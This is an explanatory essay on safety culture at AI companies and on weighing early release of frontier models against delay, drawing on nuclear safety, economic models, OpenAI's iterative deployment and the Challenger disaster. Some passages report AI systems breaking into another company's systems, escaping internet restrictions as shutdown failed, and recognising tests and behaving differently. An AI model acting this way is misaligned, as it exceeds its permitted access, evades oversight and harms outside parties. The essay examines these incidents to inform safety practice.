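# Safety culture at AI companies and the risk of releasing powerful systems before safeguards are ready

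## What safety culture, safeguards and release mean at an AI company

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety takes time or money. The idea comes from nuclear power, and investigators have since used it to explain disasters on railways, oil platforms and spacecraft. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, applied it to AI when he left in 2024, writing that the company had put products ahead of safety culture. An AI company's safety culture is tested most plainly when a model is nearly finished, customers are waiting and somebody has to decide whether it can be released.

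### Where the term comes from

An advisory group of nuclear safety experts, set up by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1985, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The group expanded on the term in 1988 but still left its meaning open. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) then defined it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". So safety comes before production, and the attention each issue gets should match how much it matters. By 2016 the IAEA had widened the wording from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general, according to the glossary entry in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019).

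Any company would claim to fit that description, and the group predicted that readers would say they did all this already. It replied that attitudes are intangible but leave traces an observer can check. For example, an observer can check whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, and how managers talk about a restart delayed for safety reasons.

Chernobyl shows how inadequate written rules can be. In 1986 the IAEA group gave great weight to the Soviet account, which blamed the operators almost entirely. In 1992 it partly revised that judgment. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, no rule forbade the power level at which the operators ran the reactor, though one should have. Other safety requirements were in the regulations, but nobody enforced them. Engineers at another plant had discovered a dangerous flaw in the control rod design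 in 1983, but nobody corrected it. The group still severely criticized the operators for one decision. When they could not reach the 700 megawatts of thermal power that their test called for, they changed the test conditions on the spot and went ahead at 200 instead of stopping to think. But the group now found that safety culture had been deficient among the designers and regulators as well as in the control room.

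An AI company with a published safety policy and a well-staffed safety team may still leave safety to specialists. The IAEA's 2002 follow-up, *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture*, describes three phases through which organisations typically pass. In the first, safety means complying with rules imposed by others. In the second, the organisation adopts its own safety goals, but specialists administer them, often with little involvement from the people doing the work. In the third, most employees take part and openly challenge poor practice. According to the report, this scheme is idealised, and the third phase still needs the rules and good engineering of the earlier ones. The report also describes how staff who see no point in a minor procedure find a way round it, a habit that can spread to vital procedures.

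*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers have failed to learn from past disasters, repeats the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that a company cannot simply install a culture. Culture cannot prevent a failure by itself, but according to the paper it makes certain acts legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one or an engineer refusing to proceed when failure looks foreseeable.

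### Frontier models and their safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which over 100 experts contributed. The result is a very large set of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI has built around several models, with a chat interface, filters and web access, and people who use it do not handle the weights.

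Safeguards are measures that limit how a model behaves and how people use it. Developers build some into the weights by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model on human ratings of its answers, and training it to withstand known tricks for drawing out harmful ones. Other safeguards surround the model. Filters screen inputs and outputs, and monitors look for misuse in users' activity or for warning signs in the model's written reasoning. Sandboxing limits what a model that acts on its own can reach, and some actions need a person's approval. The company also controls who gets access, and its security staff protect the weights from theft. Watermarks and similar marks help investigators trace a model's output once that output is in circulation.

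All of these safeguards sometimes fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filters as very effective against accidental harm but weaker against people who try to defeat them, and notes that humans who check a machine's work tend to trust it too much. Companies therefore use several layers of safeguards. Attackers still get through at a high rate, though developers have made progress. Anyone who claims that the safeguards are ready is therefore also judging how much failure is tolerable, which test results cannot determine.

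What happens to a safeguard on release also depends on where it operates. A filter on the company's servers works as long as the company runs it, and the company can improve it quickly. If the company releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter and retrain it to undo much of the model's safety training.

### From training to release, and what a company can take back

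Developers first collect and clean data, then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they alternate between adjusting the model and testing it until it meets their specifications. Up to this point, a company can undo almost anything by retraining the model, returning to an earlier version or abandoning the project, losing only time and money. The exception is theft, because a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and the company could not get it back. As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current security may not hold against sophisticated attackers.

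The next stage is usually internal deployment, in which the company's own staff and systems use the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives reasons to think this stage carries risks. Internal versions often run with fewer safeguards than customers would get, and researchers commonly use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Internal systems may also be able to do things that no customer's version can, such as change experimental code or launch training runs. The company can switch an internal system off at once, but undoing the work it has already done is harder, particularly if that work has gone into the next model.

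Outsiders see almost nothing of a system while it is used only inside the company, because internal use produces no user complaints, press coverage or independent tests. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and that competition may lead them to hold back more of these systems from customers. If that is right, the launch date is a poor guide to when the risk began.

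Release means making a model available outside the company. The main forms differ most in what the company can take back.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the company can still do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Selected customers, through the company's servers | Withdraw access, tighten filters, replace the model | Whatever those customers have already done with it |
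| Public hosted access | Anyone who signs up, through an app or a programming interface | The same, for all users at once | Harm done in the meantime, and the spread of the model's outputs |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Ask hosting sites to remove it, publish a safer version | The existing copies, and any changes their holders make |

A company can withdraw a hosted model, but this power has two limits. Customers build their work on the model, so withdrawing it after release will usually hurt them more than delaying the release would have, and the company may hesitate to do it. Withdrawal also doesn't recover advanced abilities that have already spread through distillation, in which developers train a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This can happen even when the teacher's weights stay private.

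Releasing a model's weights openly cannot be undone, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses. According to the same report, open weights also let researchers without hundreds of millions of dollars study a strong model and find its flaws, let developers adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. For a model too weak to be dangerous, those benefits may well outweigh the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach, in which developers open a model if it meets concrete, testable safety criteria and defer release if it does not.

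In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step, with a check before each step. This suits hosted models, but developers can also do it before publishing weights, by giving access first to auditors and then to larger groups. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed the technical reports of a range of open-weight models and found no mention of staged deployment. Some developers may have done it without reporting it. Early checks matter most for open-weight models because developers can change so little after the weights are published.

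### Who takes part in the decision, and what each wants

The public knows little about how companies reach these decisions, but the interests at stake are easier to identify because they follow from people's jobs.

Researchers know the model's oddities best. They generally want people to use it, since use shows whether their ideas worked and lets them move on to the next one. Product staff have made promises to customers and want a release date they can rely on. Safety staff test for dangerous abilities and for gaps in the safeguards, and above all they want time with the version that will ship. Security staff want to fix the vulnerabilities they know about before more people start looking for them. Executives weigh revenue and rivals against the damage a bad release would do. The board, where it takes part, tends to see a summary late in the process and wants an assurance it could defend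 afterwards. All of them would say they want a safe launch, but they answer for different mistakes, such as a missed date for a product manager or a missed danger for a safety lead.

Nuclear operators have an older answer to this problem in the IAEA group's 1991 scheme, under which the operating organisation is formally responsible for safety and delegates authority to a named plant manager. A large organisation also has an independent internal unit that scrutinises safety practices and reports to senior management. The board treats safety as an important item at its meetings, and pay and praise do not depend on output alone.

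Structure leaves much undecided. Suppose two AI companies have identical policies that allow a model to be released once it has passed a fixed set of tests and the head of safety has signed off. Both models passed two weeks ago. On the afternoon before launch, an engineer at each company finishes a test that the policy does not require and finds that the filter misses far more harmful requests in long conversations than in short ones. The sample is small, and the test may have a bug.

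At the first company, the launch manager asks whether the result changes anything under the policy. It doesn't, so the engineer files a ticket for the following week and the model is released on time without breaking any rules. At the second company, the engineer calls the head of safety that evening, as people there usually do. The head of safety withdraws approval until someone reruns the test, and product staff, who had told customers the date was provisional, delay the launch by four days. If the rerun shows that the result was only a bug, the second company has lost four days for nothing, and how managers respond to the engineer the next morning will strongly influence whether anyone makes such a call again.

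The first company may have been right about the result, but it launched without finding out. How much that matters depends on the form of release. The company can fix the filter a week later if it hosts the model, but not if it has published the weights. Even with a hosted model, the fix doesn't undo whatever happened in between. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the general point that when a company discovers worrying behaviour in its system, the resulting risk depends largely on its processes for identifying and responding to that behaviour.

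A reader could not have told the two companies apart from their policies. Outsiders mostly have to rely on such documents, and the published safety frameworks, which say which capabilities call for which safeguards, barely cover safety culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 8 of 12 companies a score of 10% or lower for risk culture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors also judge whether a company actively looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. But audits of whole organisations remain uncommon, and for now a statement that a model is ready rests largely on the judgement of the company that wants to release it.

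## Weighing an early release against a delay

A company that declares its own model ready can be wrong in two directions. It may release the model too early and cause harm that a few more weeks of work would have prevented, or it may hold back something useful and make nobody safer. The argument that premature release causes avoidable harm has these steps:

1. Before release, the company knows that the model could contribute to a serious harm, or would find out with reasonable testing.
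2. A safeguard against that harm exists, or the company could finish one within a feasible delay.
3. The safeguard, or the delay, would probably prevent the harm.
4. The company releases the model without it, and the harm occurs.
5. So the harm was avoidable, and the early release helped to cause it.

Harm is avoidable if it was foreseeable before release, a safeguard was available, and that safeguard or a feasible delay would more likely than not have prevented it. These three tests correspond to the first three premises. Almost any accident looks obvious afterwards, so harm counts as foreseeable only if the company could have predicted it from evidence it had or could have obtained at the time. A safeguard that the company could have finished during the delay also counts as available.

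In the earlier example, an engineer discovers just before launch that the filter is weak in long conversations. Suppose the company launches anyway, and a criminal uses a long conversation to get help that a week's work on the filter would have blocked. The resulting harm passes all three tests. If the criminal got the same help in two short messages, the harm would fail the third test, however careless the launch was.

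To conclude that the company should have waited, we would also have to show that the harm a delay could be expected to prevent outweighed the drawbacks of delaying.

### A rule for when a delay is worth it

Suppose the model is finished and the safety staff ask for T more weeks. Let p0 be the chance of serious harm if the company releases now, and p1 the chance if it does the extra work first. H is the size of the harm in money, and b is what the public gains from each week of release. Releasing now carries an expected harm of p0 × H. Waiting carries an expected harm of p1 × H and also costs the public b × T in lost benefits. Waiting is better when its total is smaller, that is, when p1 × H + b × T is less than p0 × H. Rearranged, the condition for waiting is:

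(p0 − p1) × H > b × T

In an invented example, a company can release a model now or spend four more weeks on safeguards, which would lower the chance of serious harm from 2% to 0.5%. The harm would cost $20 billion, and the public gains $50 million from each week the model is available. The delay would prevent an expected $300 million of harm and cost the public $200 million in lost benefits, so the company should wait. If the work would lower the chance only to 1.2%, the delay would prevent an expected $160 million of harm at the same cost, and the company should release the model now.

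On these figures, a four-week delay is justified only if the work done in that time lowers the chance of harm by more than one percentage point. If the company waits but nobody improves the safeguards or tests them further, p1 equals p0 and the public has lost $200 million for no gain. The benefit b includes only what the new model adds to existing ones, which may be little. Both b and H are measured for the public, so a company that counts only its own gains and losses will often get a different answer.

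A harm can be avoidable even if the company was right to release. Suppose the work that lowers the chance of harm from 2% to 0.5% takes eight weeks, and that this delay costs $400 million and prevents $300 million in expected harm. The company should then release. If the harm happens, there is a three-in-four chance that the extra work would have prevented it, so the harm passes the third test. To show that the decision was wrong, a critic also has to address the cost of the delay.

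### Irreversible harm, unknown probabilities and lessons from use

The rule is too simple in at least two ways. It treats H as a sum of money, which suits fraud better than mass death. It also leaves out the value of keeping options open. A company can still release a model after a month's delay, but it cannot take back the model's weights once it has published them.

Putting a very large dollar value on irreversible harm doesn't settle how long to delay. If H is $2 trillion, the four-week delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of harm by more than a hundredth of a percentage point. The same calculation would justify another four weeks, and another, as long as each lowered the chance by a similarly tiny amount, and nobody can measure differences that small. With harm on this scale, it is more useful to ask whether the extra work reduces the risk at all.

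The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation even for ordinary harms, because there is no long record of comparable releases. Suppose the extra work removes three quarters of the risk, as in the first example, but one expert puts p0 at 0.2% and another at 5%. The delay prevents $30 million of harm on the first estimate and $750 million on the second, so the two experts disagree about whether to delay. Giving them equal weight, which is also a guess, yields $390 million and favors waiting, but nearly all of that figure comes from the second expert's estimate.

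There is some reason to lean towards the higher estimate. The essay *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that no small team of testers, however skilled, can draw out everything a model can do as internet users will after release. A company should therefore assume that others will get further than its testers did, and leave a margin when it sets its thresholds.

The same observation also counts in favour of release, because it means that use reveals things testing misses. To account for this, we can add a term L, the value of learning those things sooner, to the cost of delay. The company should then wait only if (p0 − p1) × H exceeds b × T + L. In the first example, waiting comes out ahead by $100 million, so lessons worth more than that would favour early release. Nobody knows how to put a figure on L, and much of the disagreement about early release is about how large it is.

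### Two economic models of waiting

Two economics papers reach different conclusions about delay, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn that a technology is harmful. Both are about how fast a whole economy should adopt AI, so they apply to a single release only by analogy.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, divide the economy into sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. There is a chance μ that the new technology will at some point cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster arrives at a random time, at a rate of λ a year. Every sector using the technology then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and with probability η it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a planner more confident that none is coming. If the new technology suits all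 sectors equally well, the planner should adopt it in a sector once:

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O / (ρ − gO) + (δ − 1) × N / (ρ − gN)]

Here O and N are the sector's output with the old and the new technology, gO and gN are their growth rates, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and δ is the damage per unit of new output. The left side is what the sector gains now by switching. The right side is the current risk of getting stuck in a disaster, multiplied by what the sector would lose from then on, which is the old output it can no longer go back to plus the damage in excess of the new output.

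The planner should therefore start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and add others as disaster comes to seem less likely. Adoption usually starts slowly and accelerates later. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage would be one to five times output, and half of the sectors could not switch back. In this example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

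Faster growth in a technology's power can justify adopting it more slowly, because the damage it could do grows too, making it much worse to be stuck with. The formula divides future damage by the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate (ρ − gN). With a discount rate of 4%, that difference is 1.4% in the slower case and 0.2% in the faster one, so the same initial damage weighs seven times as much. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future. But if the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

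The 40- and 60-year figures should not be read as a timetable, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Switching early would therefore bring little gain even without the risk. The 60-year figure also depends on a growth rate very close to the discount rate. The advice about which uses should come first is more robust, since it depends on how damage and reversibility differ between uses.

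Their most debatable assumption is that evidence about harm arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people may recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also acknowledge that early use might teach people about the risks, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

Gans (2024) challenges that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He calls it "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the AI and are more likely to discover it the more they use it. In his two-period model, the planner withdraws the AI after the first period if it turns out to be harmful and withdrawal is possible.

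An invented example shows how the chance to learn can favour early use. An AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 40% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 3 in each period. The planner values the second period at 90% of the first. Without a chance to learn, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in each period and should not adopt. If full use in the first period reveals whether the AI is harmful, the planner still expects to lose 0.2 at first, but has a 60% chance of a harmless AI in the second period, which is worth 0.54 today, so adopting now has an expected gain of 0.34. If the planner could not withdraw a harmful AI, full adoption would have an expected loss of 0.38.

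Gans compares how much AI the planner should adopt in the first period with how much would be right if nobody could learn anything.

| How people learn about harm | If they can withdraw the AI | If they cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; faster or no change if the planner expects a net harm |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if the planner expects a net benefit; no change if the planner expects a net harm |

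Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that caution is warranted in some cases where a release can't be reversed. His argument for speed is strongest when a company can withdraw the AI and has no way to learn about its harms except by releasing it. He also assumes, generously, that full use reveals any harm by the end of the first period. If harm takes years to become visible, people bear the damage for longer before anyone learns from it.

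Gans argues that lab tests work well when their results carry over to the real world, as with drugs or building materials, but less well when the outcome depends on how people change their behaviour. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

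Education is also Acemoglu and Lensman's example of a change that may be impossible to reverse. Once schools have built their teaching around chatbots, they may be unable to stop, even if it becomes clear that students are learning less. The two papers may both be right about schools, and if so, the sensible course is to run a trial in a few schools that the organisers can end. Gans recommends a similar approach in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), preferring small-scale experiments to a pause while it is still possible to limit the damage.

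### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successive models and improving safeguards based on what their use reveals. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest statement of this policy. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, to arrive in a sudden jump. It therefore treated weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, and initially held back its early language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

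OpenAI argues that theory and laboratory experiments cannot predict every problem, so developers need evidence from real use to understand misuse and guide research on safeguards. Releasing models in small steps also gives society time to adapt to each one while people benefit from it. The company accepts that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might restrict the model to trusted users or a constrained setting, or release tools the model has produced but not the model itself.

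Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who considers the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Defenders will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and to stop rogue AI agents as they act, and Pachocki says OpenAI's deployment efforts will focus on this. He adds that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument is a good reason to give defenders a model early, but a weaker reason to give it to everyone on the same day, because defenders gain most from a head start.

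The argument from evidence depends on lessons carrying over from one model to the next. A company that has watched millions of people use a chatbot knows a lot about how they will use a slightly better one, but much less about a system that works alone for days. OpenAI concedes part of this, describing insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones.

Companies can also learn from use without releasing a model. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model, built to work on its own for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways its existing evaluations had missed. Staff noticed the behavior during limited, monitored use inside the company. They paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what they had seen, and strengthened the model and its safeguards. This supports OpenAI's claim that tests alone miss things. It also shows that L, the value of learning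 through release, is smaller than it first appears, since the company learned this before any customer had the model. But internal use cannot show how millions of outside users will behave.

### Robinson's objection and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" (3 October 2026). He describes iterative deployment as trial and error, in which the company looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he writes that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable.

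Robinson objects to the method of improving safeguards by learning from failures, as well as to how OpenAI carries it out. The method requires some failures to happen, which is acceptable only while they are small enough to repair, and he argues that this is ceasing to be the case. As Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports, he thinks an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single nuclear meltdown, yet AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear plants. He also doubts that tests can show beforehand whether a release is safe because, as Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports from the essay, a model may recognise a test and behave differently outside it.

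Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him asking for two changes. He wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, such as nuclear power and aviation. He also says that before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure those systems make safe choices when nobody is watching.

The incidents he cites both support and complicate his argument. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI* reports that later, after OpenAI had made improvements, a model in training got past restrictions on its internet access and the automatic shutdown failed. The second failure suggests that the company had not learned enough from the first. But the first happened during a test and the second during training, so delaying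 a public release would have prevented neither. They are evidence for stricter control of development, and they weaken the idea that a company can safely learn everything it needs before releasing a model.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits too. Tom's Hardware notes that nuclear and aviation engineers also went through trial and error, learning much of what they know from disasters. Robinson can answer that AI companies are free to use those lessons without repeating the accidents. His demand for new science is harder to weigh against the benefits of release. Nobody knows how long the research would take, so T in the delay rule has no upper limit, and the case for waiting has to depend on how large and permanent the possible harm is.

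OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage and secure. A spokesperson told The Indian Express that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. Constantin adds that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed the company's own safety tests.

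That decision is evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch for safety, but it does not refute Robinson's main claim. Holding back a model works when the company notices the danger in time, and Robinson is worried about failures that it notices only once they are under way.

### Which harms suit which argument

Iterative deployment makes the most sense for harms that are limited, quickly noticed and easy to correct on a hosted service, such as a chatbot's confusing advice about tax forms or excessive flattery of its users. Testers will miss many of these faults because they depend on what users ask and how users react. Once the model is released, the company can change it for everybody within days. A long delay would prevent little harm, and the company wouldn't learn much from it.

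The case for delay is much stronger when testers can find the danger before release. If they know that a filter fails to block help with cyberattacks, releasing the system would harm people and reveal little new. The case is strongest when a single failure would be disastrous or permanent, as with help in making a biological weapon, the publication of dangerous weights or a loss of control over the system, because any lesson would come after the harm was done. Robinson's argument holds for these harms even if it is too strict for the chatbot that flatters its users.

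The arguments for early release and for delay both apply poorly to slower social harms, such as damage to education or the loss of jobs. A four-week delay would reveal almost nothing about these harms. Releasing the system might reveal more, but the evidence could take years to appear, and by then schools and employers may depend on the technology.

A frontier model has many uses, so a company can release it for some and delay it for others. Acemoglu and Lensman analyse a policy that allows free use where the social damage would be small and bars riskier uses until a set date. They show that some version of this policy is always better than leaving adoption to firms that bear only part of the damage. A company could do something similar by opening a hosted model for everyday use while withholding its most dangerous abilities. This works only as long as the controls block access to those abilities,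 so it can't be done with open weights.

### If a rival releases anyway

Company leaders sometimes argue that holding back is pointless because a rival will release a similar model and the harm will happen regardless. We can check this argument with the delay rule. In the first example, waiting prevents $300 million of expected harm and costs $200 million in benefits. Suppose a rival's model is already available and 60% of that harm happens anyway through it. The delay then prevents only $120 million of expected harm, which seems to settle the matter in favour of release.

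But the public can use the rival's model too. If people get 60% of the lost benefits from it, the delay costs them only $80 million, and the company should still wait. When a rival's model replaces the same share of the harm and of the benefits, both sides of the rule shrink by the same proportion, so the answer does not change. The argument for releasing anyway holds only if the rival's model replaces a much larger share of the harm than of the benefits.

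A rival's release can remove most of the benefit of a delay when the risk is deliberate misuse. Somebody planning an attack needs only one model that will help, so if a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, one company's caution may protect hardly anyone. This is much less plausible for accidents. A company's agent can delete a customer's records only where a customer is running it, and a rival's release does not change how likely it is to do so. An expected release is also a weaker excuse for not delaying than an actual one, because if the rival's model is still three weeks away, a four-week delay has its full effect for the first three.

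The argument also assumes that the rival will do the same thing whatever the company does. But a release may push the rival to hurry, and a delay may make it easier for the rival to wait. Researchers use race models to study this effect. Rivals do at least discuss restraint. Constantin reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and that OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the plan, though endorsing a plan is a much weaker step than delaying a launch.

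Another difficulty arises when two companies both rely on the argument. Suppose each releases a model with the same known flaw, and an attacker who could have used either model causes serious harm with one of them. Each company can truthfully say that its own delay would have prevented nothing, because the attacker would have used the other model. If each company is judged separately, the harm fails the third test and counts as unavoidable, even though the two companies could have prevented it by both delaying four weeks.

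## What a mature safety culture requires and how far it prevents accidents

To apply the delay rule honestly, a company needs to know how likely its model is to cause serious harm, and the people who know most about that usually work several levels below the person who decides. Researchers have spent decades studying how such knowledge reaches, or fails to reach, the top of organisations that run airlines, refineries and nuclear plants. They largely agree on what a good organisation does but disagree about how many accidents this prevents, and the evidence that it prevents them is weaker than the popularity of safety culture suggests.

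### Reason's informed culture

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, thought the IAEA's definition of safety culture described an ideal but not how to reach it. *Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997) proposed a more practical goal, an "informed culture", in which the people who run a system have current knowledge of what determines its safety. Accidents are too rare to supply that knowledge, so the organisation has to collect it from near misses and regular checks. According to Reason, this takes a reporting culture, a just culture, a flexible culture and a learning culture.

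In a reporting culture, staff report their own mistakes. Reason drew five conditions for this from two aviation schemes, one run by NASA for American pilots and one by British Airways. The conditions are that staff who report are protected from discipline as far as practicable, their names stay confidential, the office that collects reports is separate from the one that can punish, staff get useful feedback quickly, and reporting is easy. Under NASA's scheme, a pilot who broke a rule escaped a penalty only if the breach was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years and reported the breach within ten days. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s.

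An AI company could copy this reporting system almost directly. An engineer who discovered that she had run an experiment with monitoring switched off would report it to a team with no say in her pay or promotion, and the team would soon tell her what it had done about it.

A just culture still punishes some acts. Reason rejected a "no blame" culture because a few unsafe acts are reckless or malicious, and staff would not respect an amnesty that covered them. British Airways drew the line at risks that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training would have taken. At an AI company, forgetting to repeat a test after a late change to the model would be an error to report, while deleting the results of a failed test would be misconduct. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) says that unclear accountability for AI systems can lead to finger-pointing, which distracts people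 from finding out how an accident happened.

Flexibility means that the people who understand a problem take control in an emergency and return it to the usual hierarchy afterwards. If a monitor flags a misbehaving agent overnight, the engineer on duty can shut it down without waiting for a vice-president's approval. Learning means being willing to make large changes when the reports call for them. A company whose safety tests finished late for three launches in a row would set launch dates only after the tests were done, instead of asking the testers to hurry.

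Reason believed that managers can build all this, because practices are easier to change than values and people who act differently may come to think differently. In practice, his view differs little from Silbey's warning that nobody can install a culture, which *Unsafe at any AUC* endorses, though the two seem to conflict. The paper adds that the organisation has to agree beforehand that a certain kind of concern will be decisive, so that people do not have to win the same argument each time.

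### The habits of high-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarized this research as five habits. The second column shows what each could mean at an AI company.

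| Habit | At an AI company |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff investigate a filter that failed without hurting anyone, and look for the same weakness elsewhere |
| Reluctance to simplify | Nobody accepts a single benchmark score as proof that a model is safe |
| Sensitivity to operations | Staff keep checking that the safeguards on a released model are running and still work |
| Commitment to resilience | Teams rehearse withdrawing a model and cutting off an agent's access |
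| Deference to expertise | In a crisis, the person who understands the fault decides, whatever their rank |

The last habit, deference to expertise, means that Weick and Sutcliffe want decisions made by the people who know most about the problem, whatever their rank. A commenter on *high reliability orgs and ai companies*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objects that deference often causes aviation accidents because crews are too timid to tell the captain that he is making a mistake. Those crews are deferring to rank rather than expertise. The objection still applies to a company whose staff assume that its most famous researcher is the expert on everything, including a security system that a junior engineer maintains.

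### The ladder from pathological to generative

The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they handle unwelcome information. Pathological organisations punish the person who brings it, bureaucratic ones tolerate that person but let the information get stuck between departments, and generative ones seek it out. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist who worked with the oil industry, expanded this into five levels, from least to most mature: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative.

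At a pathological company, the engineer who finds the day before launch that a filter is weak in long conversations keeps quiet, because the last person to delay a launch lost his job. A reactive company fixes the filter after a newspaper reports the harm. A calculative company collects safety data but tends to act only where a rule requires it, like the company that filed a ticket and launched on time. The company that delayed its launch to rerun the test acted proactively. At a generative company, somebody would probably have tested the filter in long conversations weeks earlier, because staff there look for what the required tests leave out.

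The ladder is a rough guide. In a report on emerging hazards in commercial aviation, the National Academies (2024) noted that it does not predict accidents, that organisations slip back when leaders change or grow complacent, and that one organisation can contain several cultures. An AI company's security team, for example, might be proactive while its product team is reactive. The committee also observed that the habits that make a new company good at developing products may make it harder for the company to get safety approval. It did not expect newcomers to aviation to start out proactive, and suggested that the regulator require sound safety plans before any trial and let newcomers expand as their records justified, much as in a staged release.

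### How NASA came to launch Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after its managers overruled a warning about the part that failed. A presidential commission established the sequence of events that year, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan re-examined it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

1. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers did not expect hot gas to damage them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one.
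2. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the seal had margin to spare, and NASA kept flying. As the damage recurred, they came to regard it as an acceptable risk.
3. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, gas blew past a seal. The joint was at 53°F (12°C). NASA later placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for one flight after another.
4. On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning was far colder. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended in a telephone conference that NASA not launch below 53°F.
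5. NASA managers attacked the evidence, pointing out that gas had also got past a seal on a warm day. One asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.
6. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers.
7. Thiokol now recommended launching. Its representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign, so a manager at headquarters signed instead.
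8. The NASA managers on the call did not tell the officials responsible for the final decision that Thiokol had objected.
9. Challenger launched the next morning and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

The second and third steps show what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from the rules comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed. Each successful flight made the next one look safer, although the seals were still behaving in a way their designers had not intended. The same could happen at an AI company that plans to finish a safety test before each launch. The first time the test runs two days late, a manager might make an exception and let the launch go ahead. If nothing bad happens, by the fifth launch everyone might assume that the test will finish afterwards.

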